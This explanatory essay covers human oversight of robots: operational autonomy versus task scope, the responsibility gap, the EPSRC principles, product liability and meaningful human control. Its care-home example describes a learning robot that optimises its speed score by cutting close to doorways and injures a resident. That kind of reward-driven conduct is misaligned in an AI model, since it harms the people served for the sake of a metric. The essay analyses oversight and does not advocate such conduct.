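# Limiting what robots do on their own: human responsibility for operation and single-task design

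## Autonomy and task scope: the two things that can be limited

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, uses a computer to decide what to do, and acts through motors. Because it acts physically, its mistakes can injure someone or start a fire. There are two common proposals for preventing this. The first is to keep a person in charge of the robot while it works, so that it never runs entirely on its own and a human is responsible for what it does. Supporters worry that a robot might otherwise act on a bad decision with nobody there to stop it. The second is to give the robot one job in one kind of place, and either make it unable to do much else or forbid it to. This is meant to keep the robot from doing something its designers never tested.

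Limits on autonomy and limits on task scope usually appear together. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) drew on experience with civilian robots to consider how people could keep control of weapons. It wanted human supervision, with the power to intervene and switch the machine off, as well as constraints on the task, surroundings, duration and area of operation. Armed forces already combine both kinds of limit. A survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had found 49 weapon systems that can select and attack targets without human intervention. According to the ICRC, a person supervises almost all such weapons in real time, and armed forces use them mainly to shoot down incoming projectiles in places with few civilians.

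Supervision limits a robot's operational autonomy, and restriction limits its task scope. The two are easy to confuse, but a designer can tighten either one without changing the other.

### Operational autonomy

Operational autonomy is how far a robot senses, decides and acts during a task without a human directing it. Researchers who study people working with robots mostly mean this when they define "autonomy". *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers and found 235 that stated or implied a definition, 178 of them in the operational sense. Another 238 applied the word to a robot without defining it.

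Autonomy comes in degrees, which are easier to see when a task is divided into sensing the surroundings, planning what to do, and acting. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) sets out a scale from teleoperation to full autonomy. An earlier technical report by the same three, *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, has a table of ten levels that assigns each part of the task to the human, the robot or both. Four arrangements cover most of the table.

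| Arrangement | Who senses | Who plans | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Human | Human | Human, through the robot |
| Shared autonomy | Both | Human, or both | Both, or the robot |
| Supervised autonomy | Robot, with a human watching | Robot | Robot |
| Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot |

The operator is the person who directs or supervises a robot while it works, as distinct from its owner or maker. In teleoperation, the operator controls the robot's movements remotely, looking through its cameras, picking the route and driving the arm. In shared autonomy, the robot handles some functions, such as balance or motion planning, and a human decides the rest. Shared autonomy covers a wide range. Beer and colleagues describe a robot near the low end of the scale that leaves the driving to its operator but steers away by itself when it is about to hit something. Several levels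 higher, the robot senses, plans and acts by itself, and asks the operator for a new goal when it gets stuck. In supervised autonomy, the robot does the task itself while a human watches and can intervene. In full autonomy, it works without human intervention. Beer and colleagues describe the boundaries between levels as blurred and treat each level as a rough position on a continuum.

Even a robot with a human at the controls does some things on its own. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the software of a four-rotor drone as several loops running at different speeds. A detector looks for objects in about 30 camera frames a second, a planner redraws the flight path about 10 times a second, and a controller adjusts the motors around 200 times a second to keep the drone on that path. Someone who flies such a drone by hand takes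 over the planning but leaves the balancing to the machine, because no pilot could make 200 corrections a second. Whether the human or the machine is in control therefore depends on the loop.

Autonomy is hard to quantify. One measure is the percentage of working time in which the robot needs no human help. A purely teleoperated robot scores 0 per cent, while one that selects and hands over medication but relies on a person to direct its driving might score 75 per cent. Beer and colleagues are wary of this measure because the time between interventions also depends on the robot's speed, the quality of the controls and how much the operator trusts the robot. An operator who trusts a bad robot too much will leave it alone for longer, which makes it appear more autonomous. Beer and colleagues suggest also counting the subtasks the robot completes.

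Kim and colleagues object to the arithmetic itself. The robots in a drone swarm can be actively pursuing goals while their operator is also busy, and a robot that wanders at random has neither an operator nor a goal. The absence of a human therefore does not show that a robot is directing itself toward a goal. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in medicine, raises a related problem with giving a robot a single autonomy level. Two clinical robots could share a level but differ in who sets the goals, who approves risky actions, who can override the machine and who remains accountable. These are often the details that matter for safety, and the sense-plan-act table omits them.

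A robot becomes autonomous when people stop directing it, even if the program that takes over is crude. The ICRC points out that a weapon with a very simple design can still choose its own targets, and that existing autonomous weapons generally run on simple rule-based software.

### Task scope

Task scope is the range of tasks, places and objects a robot is built or permitted to deal with. It has three parts: the information the robot has, where and how it can move, and which tasks it may do. A robot vacuum is narrow in all three. It has data about floors and obstacles, it rolls on small wheels and so cannot clean a staircase, and it accepts very few instructions other than to clean.

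Each part can be limited separately. A hospital courier robot may travel every corridor in the building but run only one kind of errand. A robot arm bolted to a laboratory bench can't travel at all, but its software may draw on a model trained on a large share of the internet. Anyone who proposes to "limit what a robot can do" therefore has to say which part they mean, because restricting the arm's knowledge and bolting it to the bench require quite different engineering.

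A single-purpose robot is designed for one task, while a general-purpose robot takes open-ended instructions and attempts many kinds of task. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose robot as a system that receives an instruction, for example in ordinary language, along with sensor readings such as vision and touch, and then changes something in the world. The same machine might cook a meal, fold laundry and repair a car. This range of tasks creates hazards that have little to do with collisions. Someone who tells a robot to "clean the kitchen" expects, without saying so, that it will not mix bleach with ammonia. A robot vacuum does not need to know that the mixture is dangerous, because it cannot pick up the bottles.

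The vacuum is limited by how it is built, but a robot can also be limited by what it is permitted to do. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft scheme from the company Wybe Labs, is based on this distinction. It treats capability as a property of the machine and permission as something that depends on where the robot works and among whom. Each permission would cover one identified robot, one class of task and one site, and would set the level of autonomy as a separate entry, from teleoperated at the bottom to unsupervised at the top. The same robot could hold one permission for a warehouse and a stricter one for a care home. This flexibility is attractive, but it is also a weakness, because whoever controls the software can lift the limits in a minute, without the physical changes needed to give a vacuum arms.

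### How the two vary separately

Sorting machines by both properties is an old idea. Parsons and Kearsley (1981), in *Human Factors and Robotics*, a paper for the US Army, wrote that classes of automation differ in how autonomous they are and how general their capabilities are. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of robot.

| | Narrow scope | Broad scope |
|---|---|---|
| **A human operates it** | Bomb disposal robot | Remotely driven humanoid |
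| **It runs on its own** | Robot vacuum | Household robot that takes any instruction |

The bomb disposal robot's task is only roughly narrow. It was built to approach, inspect and deal with suspicious objects, but it can also carry other things. The remotely driven humanoid has a wider range, because its operator can attempt much of what a person could do with their arms and hands. Nobody has narrowed its job, but it does nothing without a human. The vacuum, by contrast, can run while its owner is out for the afternoon, and its design limits the harm it can do.

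*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, a study published in January 2026, varied how much of each kitchen chore robots did on their own while keeping the kinds of chores the same. Users gave the robots commands with their eyes and with EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user steered by gaze and ordered each action. At the middle level, the user looked at a landmark and the robot drove there by itself. At the highest level, the user only chose a food or drink, and the robot did both the driving and the grasping.

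A robot's autonomy depends on the task. Beer and colleagues illustrate this with the Roomba, a robot vacuum, which is autonomous at vacuuming a flat floor. If the job also includes picking up objects, cleaning the filter and emptying the bin, the Roomba does only part of it and counts as semi-autonomous. Adding a staircase changes the classification again. Calling a robot "fully autonomous" therefore means little unless one names the task. The grid still works, because it places each robot by how it performs its own job. But a robot given a wider scope may need help with the added tasks, so an earlier finding about its autonomy may no longer hold.

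### What each limit does on its own

A person in charge can make judgements that nobody could have written down beforehand. Sinha and colleagues give the example of turning off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. With a bare list of permitted tasks, the robot is either allowed to switch off the power at any time or forbidden to do it even during maintenance. An operator can check the schedule first, and can also stop a permitted task if a child walks into the room.

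That protection lasts only while the operator can control what happens. According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of taking back control or shutting the machine down. If the radio link drops, or the operator looks away at the wrong moment, the machine is no longer supervised in practice. Supervision also offers no protection against an operator who wants to hurt someone.

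Narrow scope helps in these cases because it does not depend on anyone's attention or good intentions. A vacuum without arms cannot hand a knife to a toddler, even when no one is watching. According to the ICRC's analysis, limits on task, place, time and area also make the consequences of using a robot easier to predict. Testers can cover a larger share of the possible situations when there are fewer of them. But narrowing the task does not improve the robot's decisions within it. A welding arm that blindly repeats its path will hit anyone standing in the way, even though it is only doing the welding it is permitted to do. The restriction also does not settle who is responsible for the injury.

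Up to a point, a stricter limit on either autonomy or task scope can make up for a looser limit on the other. The ICRC holds that the more complex the task and the surroundings, the less autonomy people can tolerate, especially where lives are at risk. By the same reasoning, a robot with a narrower task can be allowed more autonomy. Eide and Holt include a similar trade-off in their scheme. A robot that physically assists people would need live human supervision, and a good record in a hospital or care home would not count towards permission to work in a private household. They reason that a teleoperated robot does harm only when its operator does, while one running unobserved for long periods can do harm through its own errors. The claim about teleoperation is too strong, since a joint can fail or a connection can drop even with an excellent operator, but the general point seems right.

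Each limit can substitute for the other only in some cases. A human in charge can compensate for a robot's broad scope when the danger is an accident, but not when the danger is that person misusing the robot. A narrow scope can compensate for the lack of an operator only when the permitted task is harmless. Handling a live explosive, for example, is a narrow task but is not safe to leave unattended.

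### From the taught path to the open instruction

Hardly anyone had to choose a scope for the first generation of industrial robots, because the technology already limited what they could do. Parsons and Kearsley estimated that the world had about 10,000 of them in 1981, most in the United States and Japan. A common way to program one was to lead the arm through the motion by hand, or with a control box, while it recorded the path or a series of points. The robot then repeated that one path on cue. Its sensing came largely from interlocks, switches and detectors that keep one machine from moving until another is out of the way. For example, the jaws of a metal press would not close until the robot had withdrawn its hand. The arm stood in its own workspace, commonly behind a fence.

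The arm itself was fairly versatile. With a different tool and a new recording, it could spray paint, weld or load a machine, unlike dedicated machines that only fill bottles or only make light bulbs. Engineers limited it to one task through its program and surroundings. Gammelli and colleagues describe this as the hallmark of classical automation: designers shape the robot and factory together so that the robot doesn't need to make decisions while it runs. The early industrial robot is therefore hard to place on a scale of autonomy, because nobody directed its movements from moment to moment, yet it decided almost nothing. Programming by goal, where the operator states the result and the software finds the steps, was still a research topic.

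Robots that follow open-ended instructions have lost both of these accidental protections. Their designers cannot specify every situation in advance, as Gammelli and colleagues say of autonomous robots generally, and cannot count on continuous human supervision to handle surprises. Robots can call for help when they are unsure, but this is only a partial solution. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that asks too readily can overwhelm its operators and slow the work, and that uncertainty alone will not reveal every dangerous moment. Whoever builds or deploys such a robot must now decide how much it may attempt and how closely a person supervises it. Some of these decisions are already needed. Eide and Holt note that the manufacturer 1X Technologies is shipping a two-legged robot called NEO for use in the home, where nobody has arranged the surroundings to suit the machine.

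## What it means for a human to be responsible for a robot

People who want a human in charge of every robot usually also want that human to be responsible for what the robot does. "Responsible" has several meanings, and an arrangement can make someone responsible in one sense but not in others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, moral responsibility overlaps with liability, blameworthiness, causality and the duties of a role. In a single robot accident, these may not all apply to the same person.

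### One accident, four senses of "responsible"

Suppose a care home buys a robot that carries meals and drinks to its residents. The robot keeps learning after the sale, and its software scores it on how quickly it finishes a round. Within three months it has learned to cut close to doorways, which saves a few seconds each time. One day it clips a resident's walking frame, and she falls and breaks her hip.

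The robot is responsible for the fall in the causal sense, just as a wet floor might be. The care assistant who sent it down the corridor and the engineers who scored it on speed are also responsible in this sense, because the fall would not have happened without them. This doesn't imply that any of them did wrong.

Responsibility can also mean holding a role. The home's manager may have the job of supervising the robot, and the robot's maker may have promised to check the software every month. These duties exist before anything goes wrong, so the manager could be responsible in this sense for ten years without an accident.

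Responsibility can also be financial. The resident needs treatment, and the maker, the home or an insurer may owe her compensation. A company is sometimes legally required to pay even if it took every reasonable care.

It is harder to decide who deserves blame. The manager deserves some if she read two reports of near misses and left the robot running. But there may be nobody to blame if the maker tested the robot properly, the robot developed the behavior only because of this building's narrow doorways, and none of the staff noticed it. This could be true even if the resident knows what caused her fall, who supervised the robot and who will pay her.

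*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles, which distinguishes five things that might be missing when a machine acts autonomously: someone to account publicly for a harm, someone to blame, someone to pay, someone with a duty to prevent the harm, and someone disposed to take that duty seriously. Of these, the care home may lack only someone to blame.

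### The Principles of Robotics

In September 2010 two British research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robots where people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science drafted five rules. The rules appeared online in 2011, and a journal reprinted them in 2017 as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues). One rule restricts the design of robots as weapons, and two others concern responsibility.

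The group started from the three laws that Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either. Boden and colleagues thought these laws unworkable because no robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm, and even people get confused about what an instruction means. Asimov's own stories are full of loopholes. The group's main objection was that Asimov's laws govern robots, whereas real laws must apply to the people who design and use robots.

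Rule 2 therefore begins "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", and it asks people to design and operate robots, as far as practicable, to comply with existing laws and rights, including privacy. The commentary gives the example of a care robot that watches a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. The data may be medically useful, but the designer also has to respect the person's privacy and their right to refuse treatment, for instance by fitting an off-switch. Boden and colleagues say that designers must think ahead about robots that learn, that users may make a robot do things its designers never foresaw, and that an owner sometimes has to supervise the user, as a parent does after buying a robot for a child. If a robot breaks the law, one or more people are always responsible.

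Rule 5 reads "The person with legal responsibility for a robot should be attributed," meaning that anyone should be able to find out who that person is. In Britain, the vehicle licensing agency keeps a register that names a keeper for every car, but nobody has to register as the owner of a cat or dog. The authors preferred the car model for robots, because people harmed by a robot will want someone to stop it and may want compensation. The register might cover every robot, or only those whose ownership is not obvious, such as a robot that roams outside a house or works in a school. Alternatively, each robot could come with a searchable online licence naming its maker and the person who acquired it.

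A register like this identifies someone to contact. The registered keeper of a British car need not own it and may not have been driving when it crashed. Boden and colleagues accept this limitation and describe the register as a starting point for an injured person. The designer and user could still share the liability, or one could transfer it to the other.

Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, agrees with the general direction of the rules but complains that they mix up law and ethics. A designer who reads that robots "should" comply with the law might think this is optional, even though a court can already punish designers who break it. The phrase "as far as is practicable" strengthens that impression, because people must obey the law even when it is not practicable. The rules also leave out ethical demands that go beyond the law. On rule 5, Müller points out that the responsible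 "person" will often be a company, and doubts that there is only one, because the user, the seller and the manufacturer can all have responsibilities.

Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, worries about what happens to responsibility when a robot takes over a person's work. If humans are responsible and robots are not, responsibility for the job either moves to another human or is overlooked. A care assistant who forgets a task is to blame for carelessness, but when a robot does the task, the same failure may look like an equipment fault.

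Boddington's main example is a robotic system that helps elderly hospital patients to drink, since dehydration is a common and serious problem on wards. The system never spills, scalds or gives anyone too much. But better-hydrated patients may wet the bed more often, so staff fit catheters, and some patients develop incontinence that rarely goes away. These patients need specialist accommodation and occupy hospital beds while they wait for it. Others fall on the way to the toilet. Because the robot has worked perfectly, its registered keeper would have little idea what they were responsible for. Boddington concludes that naming a single responsible person may be unrealistic, and wants robot makers and users to study such effects together on the ward.

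Bryson (2016), one of the rules' fourteen authors, had already defended them at a workshop for their fifth anniversary. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, she says their whole purpose was to communicate that responsibility for robots is no different from responsibility for other manufactured goods. A robot's maker should answer for it exactly as the maker of a car or power tool does. In her view, this needed stating because people readily treat robots as persons, and a company or government could exploit the confusion by blaming the robot. She defends rule 5 with the example of a car that has smashed into a house. Even if the car is empty, its number plate leads to the owner, and the same should be true of a robot. She adds that drones have since created this problem, and that some countries now require licences for them.

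Bryson's defence largely answers the complaint that the rules repeat existing law, because they were meant to. It answers Boddington less well. Number plates work well when an identifiable machine has visibly hit something, but the harm on the hospital ward involves no collision and comes from how the robot and the staff interact.

### The responsibility gap

Rule 2 assumes that some human is always responsible. Two philosophical papers argue that this will be false for certain machines if "responsible" means deserving blame. In outline, their shared argument is as follows.

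1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Some autonomous robots cause harm that no human controlled or could have foreseen.
3. A robot cannot itself deserve blame.
4. So for some of the harm that robots cause, nobody deserves blame.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), uses a candle to illustrate how responsibility depends on control. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns the house down, that person is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because no user could have expected it. For a complicated machine, the operating manual tells the operator how the machine will behave. With that information, the operator takes over control from the manufacturer, and with it responsibility.

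The manufacturer of a machine that keeps learning cannot give the user a fixed list of its behaviours. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, so it has to make some mistakes to improve. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which learns that galloping makes its battery last longer and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Matthias doubts that anyone could justly hold either of them responsible.

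Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers who could be blamed if an autonomous aircraft knowingly bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons and were trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will make choices they did not predict. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that blaming something makes sense only if people could punish it, and that it can be punished only if it can suffer in a way others would take seriously. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not fully control them but are too immature to bear the blame themselves.

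Matthias's argument applies to any robot that learns while it works, but Sparrow's is about future weapons that act on something like their own beliefs and values. Sparrow says the "fire and forget" missiles of his day raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, so his argument doesn't apply to every machine that people call autonomous.

### From the gap to a human in charge

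The argument above ends with a claim about blame. Many people also conclude from the responsibility gap that a human should stay in charge of robots, but that conclusion requires a further premise, that it is wrong to use a machine if nobody could answer for serious harm it might cause.

Sparrow defends this extra premise for war. He argues that armies owe it to their enemies to have someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what their reasons were. An army that fails to do this, he says, treats its enemies like vermin. He allows for genuine accidents, and objects only to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

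In civilian life the premise is much harder to accept. Matthias himself describes a technician who drives a Mars rover remotely, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician or anyone else, and society absorbs the loss. A broken hip is worse than a lost rover, but people also tolerate some injuries that are no one's fault, such as a rare reaction to a properly tested medicine.

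A human in charge must also be able to restore the missing control, and Matthias doubts that this is always possible. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. A person also couldn't supervise, moment by moment, a computer that directs 16 lifts in a 90-storey building. Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concludes that law and moral practice will have to change.

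Sparrow is somewhat more hopeful about human control. He thinks that requiring a person to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the responsibility gap for a while, but that faster combat and vulnerable radio links will push armies to drop the requirement. Even a human who makes the final decision may depend on a machine's judgement, like a fighter pilot who fires because the computer has labelled an aircraft as hostile. The responsibility gap is therefore a reason to put a human in charge only where that person can understand the robot and stop it in time. Elsewhere, the operator risks being blamed for what they could not control.

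### How well the argument holds up

A person can be responsible for a harm without foreseeing exactly how it will happen. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite. Danaher reports that some philosophers apply the same reasoning to robots and treat their owners like the owners of trained animals. The maker of the care robot could not have foreseen its habit of cutting close to doorways, but could have foreseen that a robot scored on speed might start to hurry. Matthias partly concedes this when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. On this broader view of foresight, the only harms for which nobody is responsible are those of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, which is a much smaller class.

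The claim that no human has control is also weaker than it first appears, because a manufacturer decides whether a robot keeps learning after sale and which parts of its behaviour can change. A fixed speed limit would have stopped the robot dog from galloping indoors, even though galloping saves battery power. Matthias may be right that some machines have to learn on the job, but that doesn't mean they must be free to learn how fast to run near a child. Often the harder problem is that dozens of people each had a little control, which makes blame difficult to divide but doesn't remove it.

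The claim that a robot cannot deserve blame seems right for present-day machines, though *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, disputes it. Danaher also mentions the philosopher Christian List's proposal to treat some AI systems like companies, which the law can already hold responsible although they are not people. But a fine costs a company money, and its managers can respond by changing how it works. Since a robot has no money or managers, punishing it would mostly give its owner an excuse to avoid responsibility.

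Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the whole argument. As Danaher summarises the reply, if responsibility can be traced to a human, there is no gap; if it cannot, and a machine is not a fitting target for blame, then the demand to blame someone was mistaken from the start, so there is still no gap. This is less of a refutation than it seems. *Responsibility gaps*, an introduction to the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much people strongly feel someone should bear. Tigard agrees that in some cases nobody deserves blame, and tells people to give up the feeling that somebody does, which the injured resident might reasonably refuse to do.

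Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could close the gap by accepting "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous robot does. This guarantees that somebody will answer for the robot. But volunteering to be punished for an act they could not control does not make someone deserve the punishment, and Sparrow's complaint about unfairness to the commanding officer still applies.

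Müller replies more practically that other products before robots have caused harm for which it was hard to identify a liable individual, and that the sophisticated legal rules that already exist may well be enough. In the care home, the maker already has a duty to sell a safe robot, and the home has a duty to look after its residents. Duties like these cover a large share of the troubling cases, though they make it easier to decide who is liable than who deserves blame.

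Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes a few of them. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which whoever decides will fail someone they owed something to. Doctors faced such choices early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had to allocate scarce ventilators. The person who decides may suffer guilt for years and attract unfair blame. Handing the decision to a machine, which suffers neither, can spare people this burden, provided that nobody then blames them for the machine's decision.

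Danaher considers the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's objection that hospital managers who let a machine allocate resources are as responsible as if they had made the decisions themselves. He answers that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the outcome is painful, much as two parties can sensibly send a dispute to an arbitrator. He admits that companies could abuse his argument by calling any awkward decision tragic. To prevent this, he wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice, and he suggests social insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm. With these limits his argument is plausible, but it covers little of what robots do. The makers of the care robot, for example, faced no tragic choice about its speed through doorways, because they could have slowed it down without wronging anybody.

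### Who has to pay

Liability without fault can get the resident compensation without settling who was to blame. Most legal systems give an injured person more than one kind of claim. In a negligence claim, she must prove that someone, such as the home or its staff, failed to take reasonable care. In a product liability claim, she must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her. A European directive of 1985 made producers pay for injuries from defective products even if they had not been careless. But its drafters had physical goods in mind, and lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product.

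The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether it comes inside a machine, as a download or as an online service. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Older robots stay under the 1985 rules. Great Britain left the EU before the revision and relies on its Consumer Protection Act of 1987.

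Several of the new provisions fit cases like Matthias's robot dog. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still under their control. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the victim has shown that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

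If the care home bought a robot that came onto the market after the cut-off date, the resident would probably have a strong claim against the maker, and she wouldn't need to find the engineer who chose the scoring system. But the maker could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence. If the home had substantially modified the robot without the maker's involvement and then put it back into use, the home could count as the manufacturer.

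Criminal law is much less flexible than strict liability. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Criminal charges against a person for a robot's actions could therefore be both unfair and hard to prove.

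### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to prevent responsibility gaps. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and many governments supported the idea but nobody had worked out in detail what it required. Having a person present is not enough for such control. Someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on is part of the process but controls very little. The same is true of a supervisor who can't react properly under the circumstances or who misunderstands what the machine can do.

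On one account, a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, called tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives the example of a passenger who wants a self-driving car to get home in time for a football match. The passenger also wants to arrive alive, so a car that tracks human reasons won't take sharp bends at high speed, and it will obey a stop sign even if its owner usually ignores it.

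In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which applies the theory to cars, control depends mainly on whether the machine's behaviour changes as its controllers' reasons change, whereas engineers generally ask how strongly a controller's commands affect a machine. On the paper's view, a robot could work by itself all day and still be under meaningful control. The care robot was not under meaningful control, because its driving responded only to the clock, while the staff wanted residents to be safe as well as to get their meals promptly.

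The tracing condition requires that the outcome of a system's operation can be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and use. According to Kozlovski, that person must understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. He discusses the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Afterwards people debated who should be held responsible: the car's designers, its software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who had allowed it on the road, or Uber itself. Arbitrarily picking the driver or an engineer would not satisfy the tracing condition. The responsible person needs suitable training, and the system must make it technically possible for them to act.

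The tracing condition therefore demands much more than rule 5 of the Principles. A register could name the care home's manager as the robot's keeper on the day it arrives. To meet the tracing condition, someone would also have to teach her that the robot changes its routes as it learns, show her how to spot a bad change, and give her a way to correct it.

The theory leaves the designer to decide how well the responsible person must understand the machine, and whose reasons count when people disagree. The first question is difficult because an engineer's understanding differs greatly from a care manager's. Kozlovski argues that tracking and tracing both run into trouble when reasons don't favour any one option, which sometimes happens even after someone has weighed them all. Suppose two residents ring for the robot at the same moment, one because she is thirsty and the other because he has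 dropped his glasses. If there is no better reason to help one first, the robot cannot find the right answer by tracking human reasons. The home could adopt a rule for such cases, such as always going to the nearer room, but a person would have to choose that rule and be ready to defend it to the resident who waits.

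## When a human in charge has real control

Naming a care home's manager as the person responsible for its drinks robot does not help if the robot knocks a resident over at three in the morning, when the manager is asleep at home and cannot stop it.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) examines mismatches between a person's role and what their actions contribute to the result. A mismatch can arise when an organisation gives someone a duty without the authority to carry it out, which Douer and Meyer call a double bind. It can also arise when the person has full authority but the machine is too opaque to supervise, or when their decisions have little effect because of chance.

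The ICRC's conditions for supervision were that the supervisor is aware of the situation, has time to intervene and has working controls. Her awareness should preferably not depend on the robot's own reports. She also needs enough competence to tell a harmless oddity from a dangerous one, and the authority to act. A night nurse lacks that authority in practice if her employer reprimands her every time she halts a delivery. A supervisor who lacks any one of these can lose control, even if the robot has an excellent stop button.

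### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer propose a number for how much a person contributes. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is counted in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none. If $Y$ is the machine's recommendation and $X$ is what the person finally does, the human share is

$$\text{Resp} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the final action before anyone sees the recommendation, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the action, because the person then adds nothing, and 1 if the recommendation doesn't help predict the action.

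For example, a sorting robot might recommend "keep" for half of the items and "discard" for the other half, while a worker confirms or reverses each recommendation. If she reverses 10 per cent of each kind, the final actions still split evenly, so $H(X)$ is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is $-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9$, or about 0.47 bits, so her share is about 0.47.

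| How often the worker reverses the robot | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1 per cent of the time | 0.08 |
| 10 per cent | 0.47 |
| 50 per cent | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The last two rows show that the score has little to do with good judgement. A worker who ignores the robot and tosses a coin gets a perfect score, while one who always does the opposite of what the robot recommends gets zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her action. The formula does not include whether a reversal was wise, and a single reversal hardly affects the average, so a supervisor who agrees with the machine for a year and then overrides it to prevent a fire gets little credit.

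Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system that labels each object as a target or not, with an operator who always makes the final decision. They assumed that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is, and has some information of her own. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her share falls below 20 per cent, and at three times as good it is close to zero, because she rarely has a good reason to overrule the machine.

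The calculation gives the same share whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless she objects. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that this result depends on leaving time out of the model. In practice, if the operator is distracted for five seconds, the first kind of weapon keeps waiting while the second kind fires.

They conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading and even futile, which goes somewhat too far. An operator whose average share is small doesn't determine most outcomes, and it would be unfair to blame her as though she did. But a person who corrects one recommendation in a thousand may still be worth employing if that recommendation would have killed somebody.

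### How much people contribute, and how much they think they do

Real operators are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with what people did. Sixty students acted as factory inspectors, accepting or rejecting rectangles on a screen. They knew that defective rectangles tended to be longer, and a red or green light showed how an automatic classifier had labelled each one. Half of the students had rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and half had easier ones. Every student worked with both a weak classifier, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87 per cent.

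| Student's own task | Classifier | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The model did well except when students who were poor at telling good items from bad had a good classifier. These students overrated their own eyesight and overruled the classifier far too often. They would have been more accurate if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the classifier's light, so their larger contribution made the work worse.

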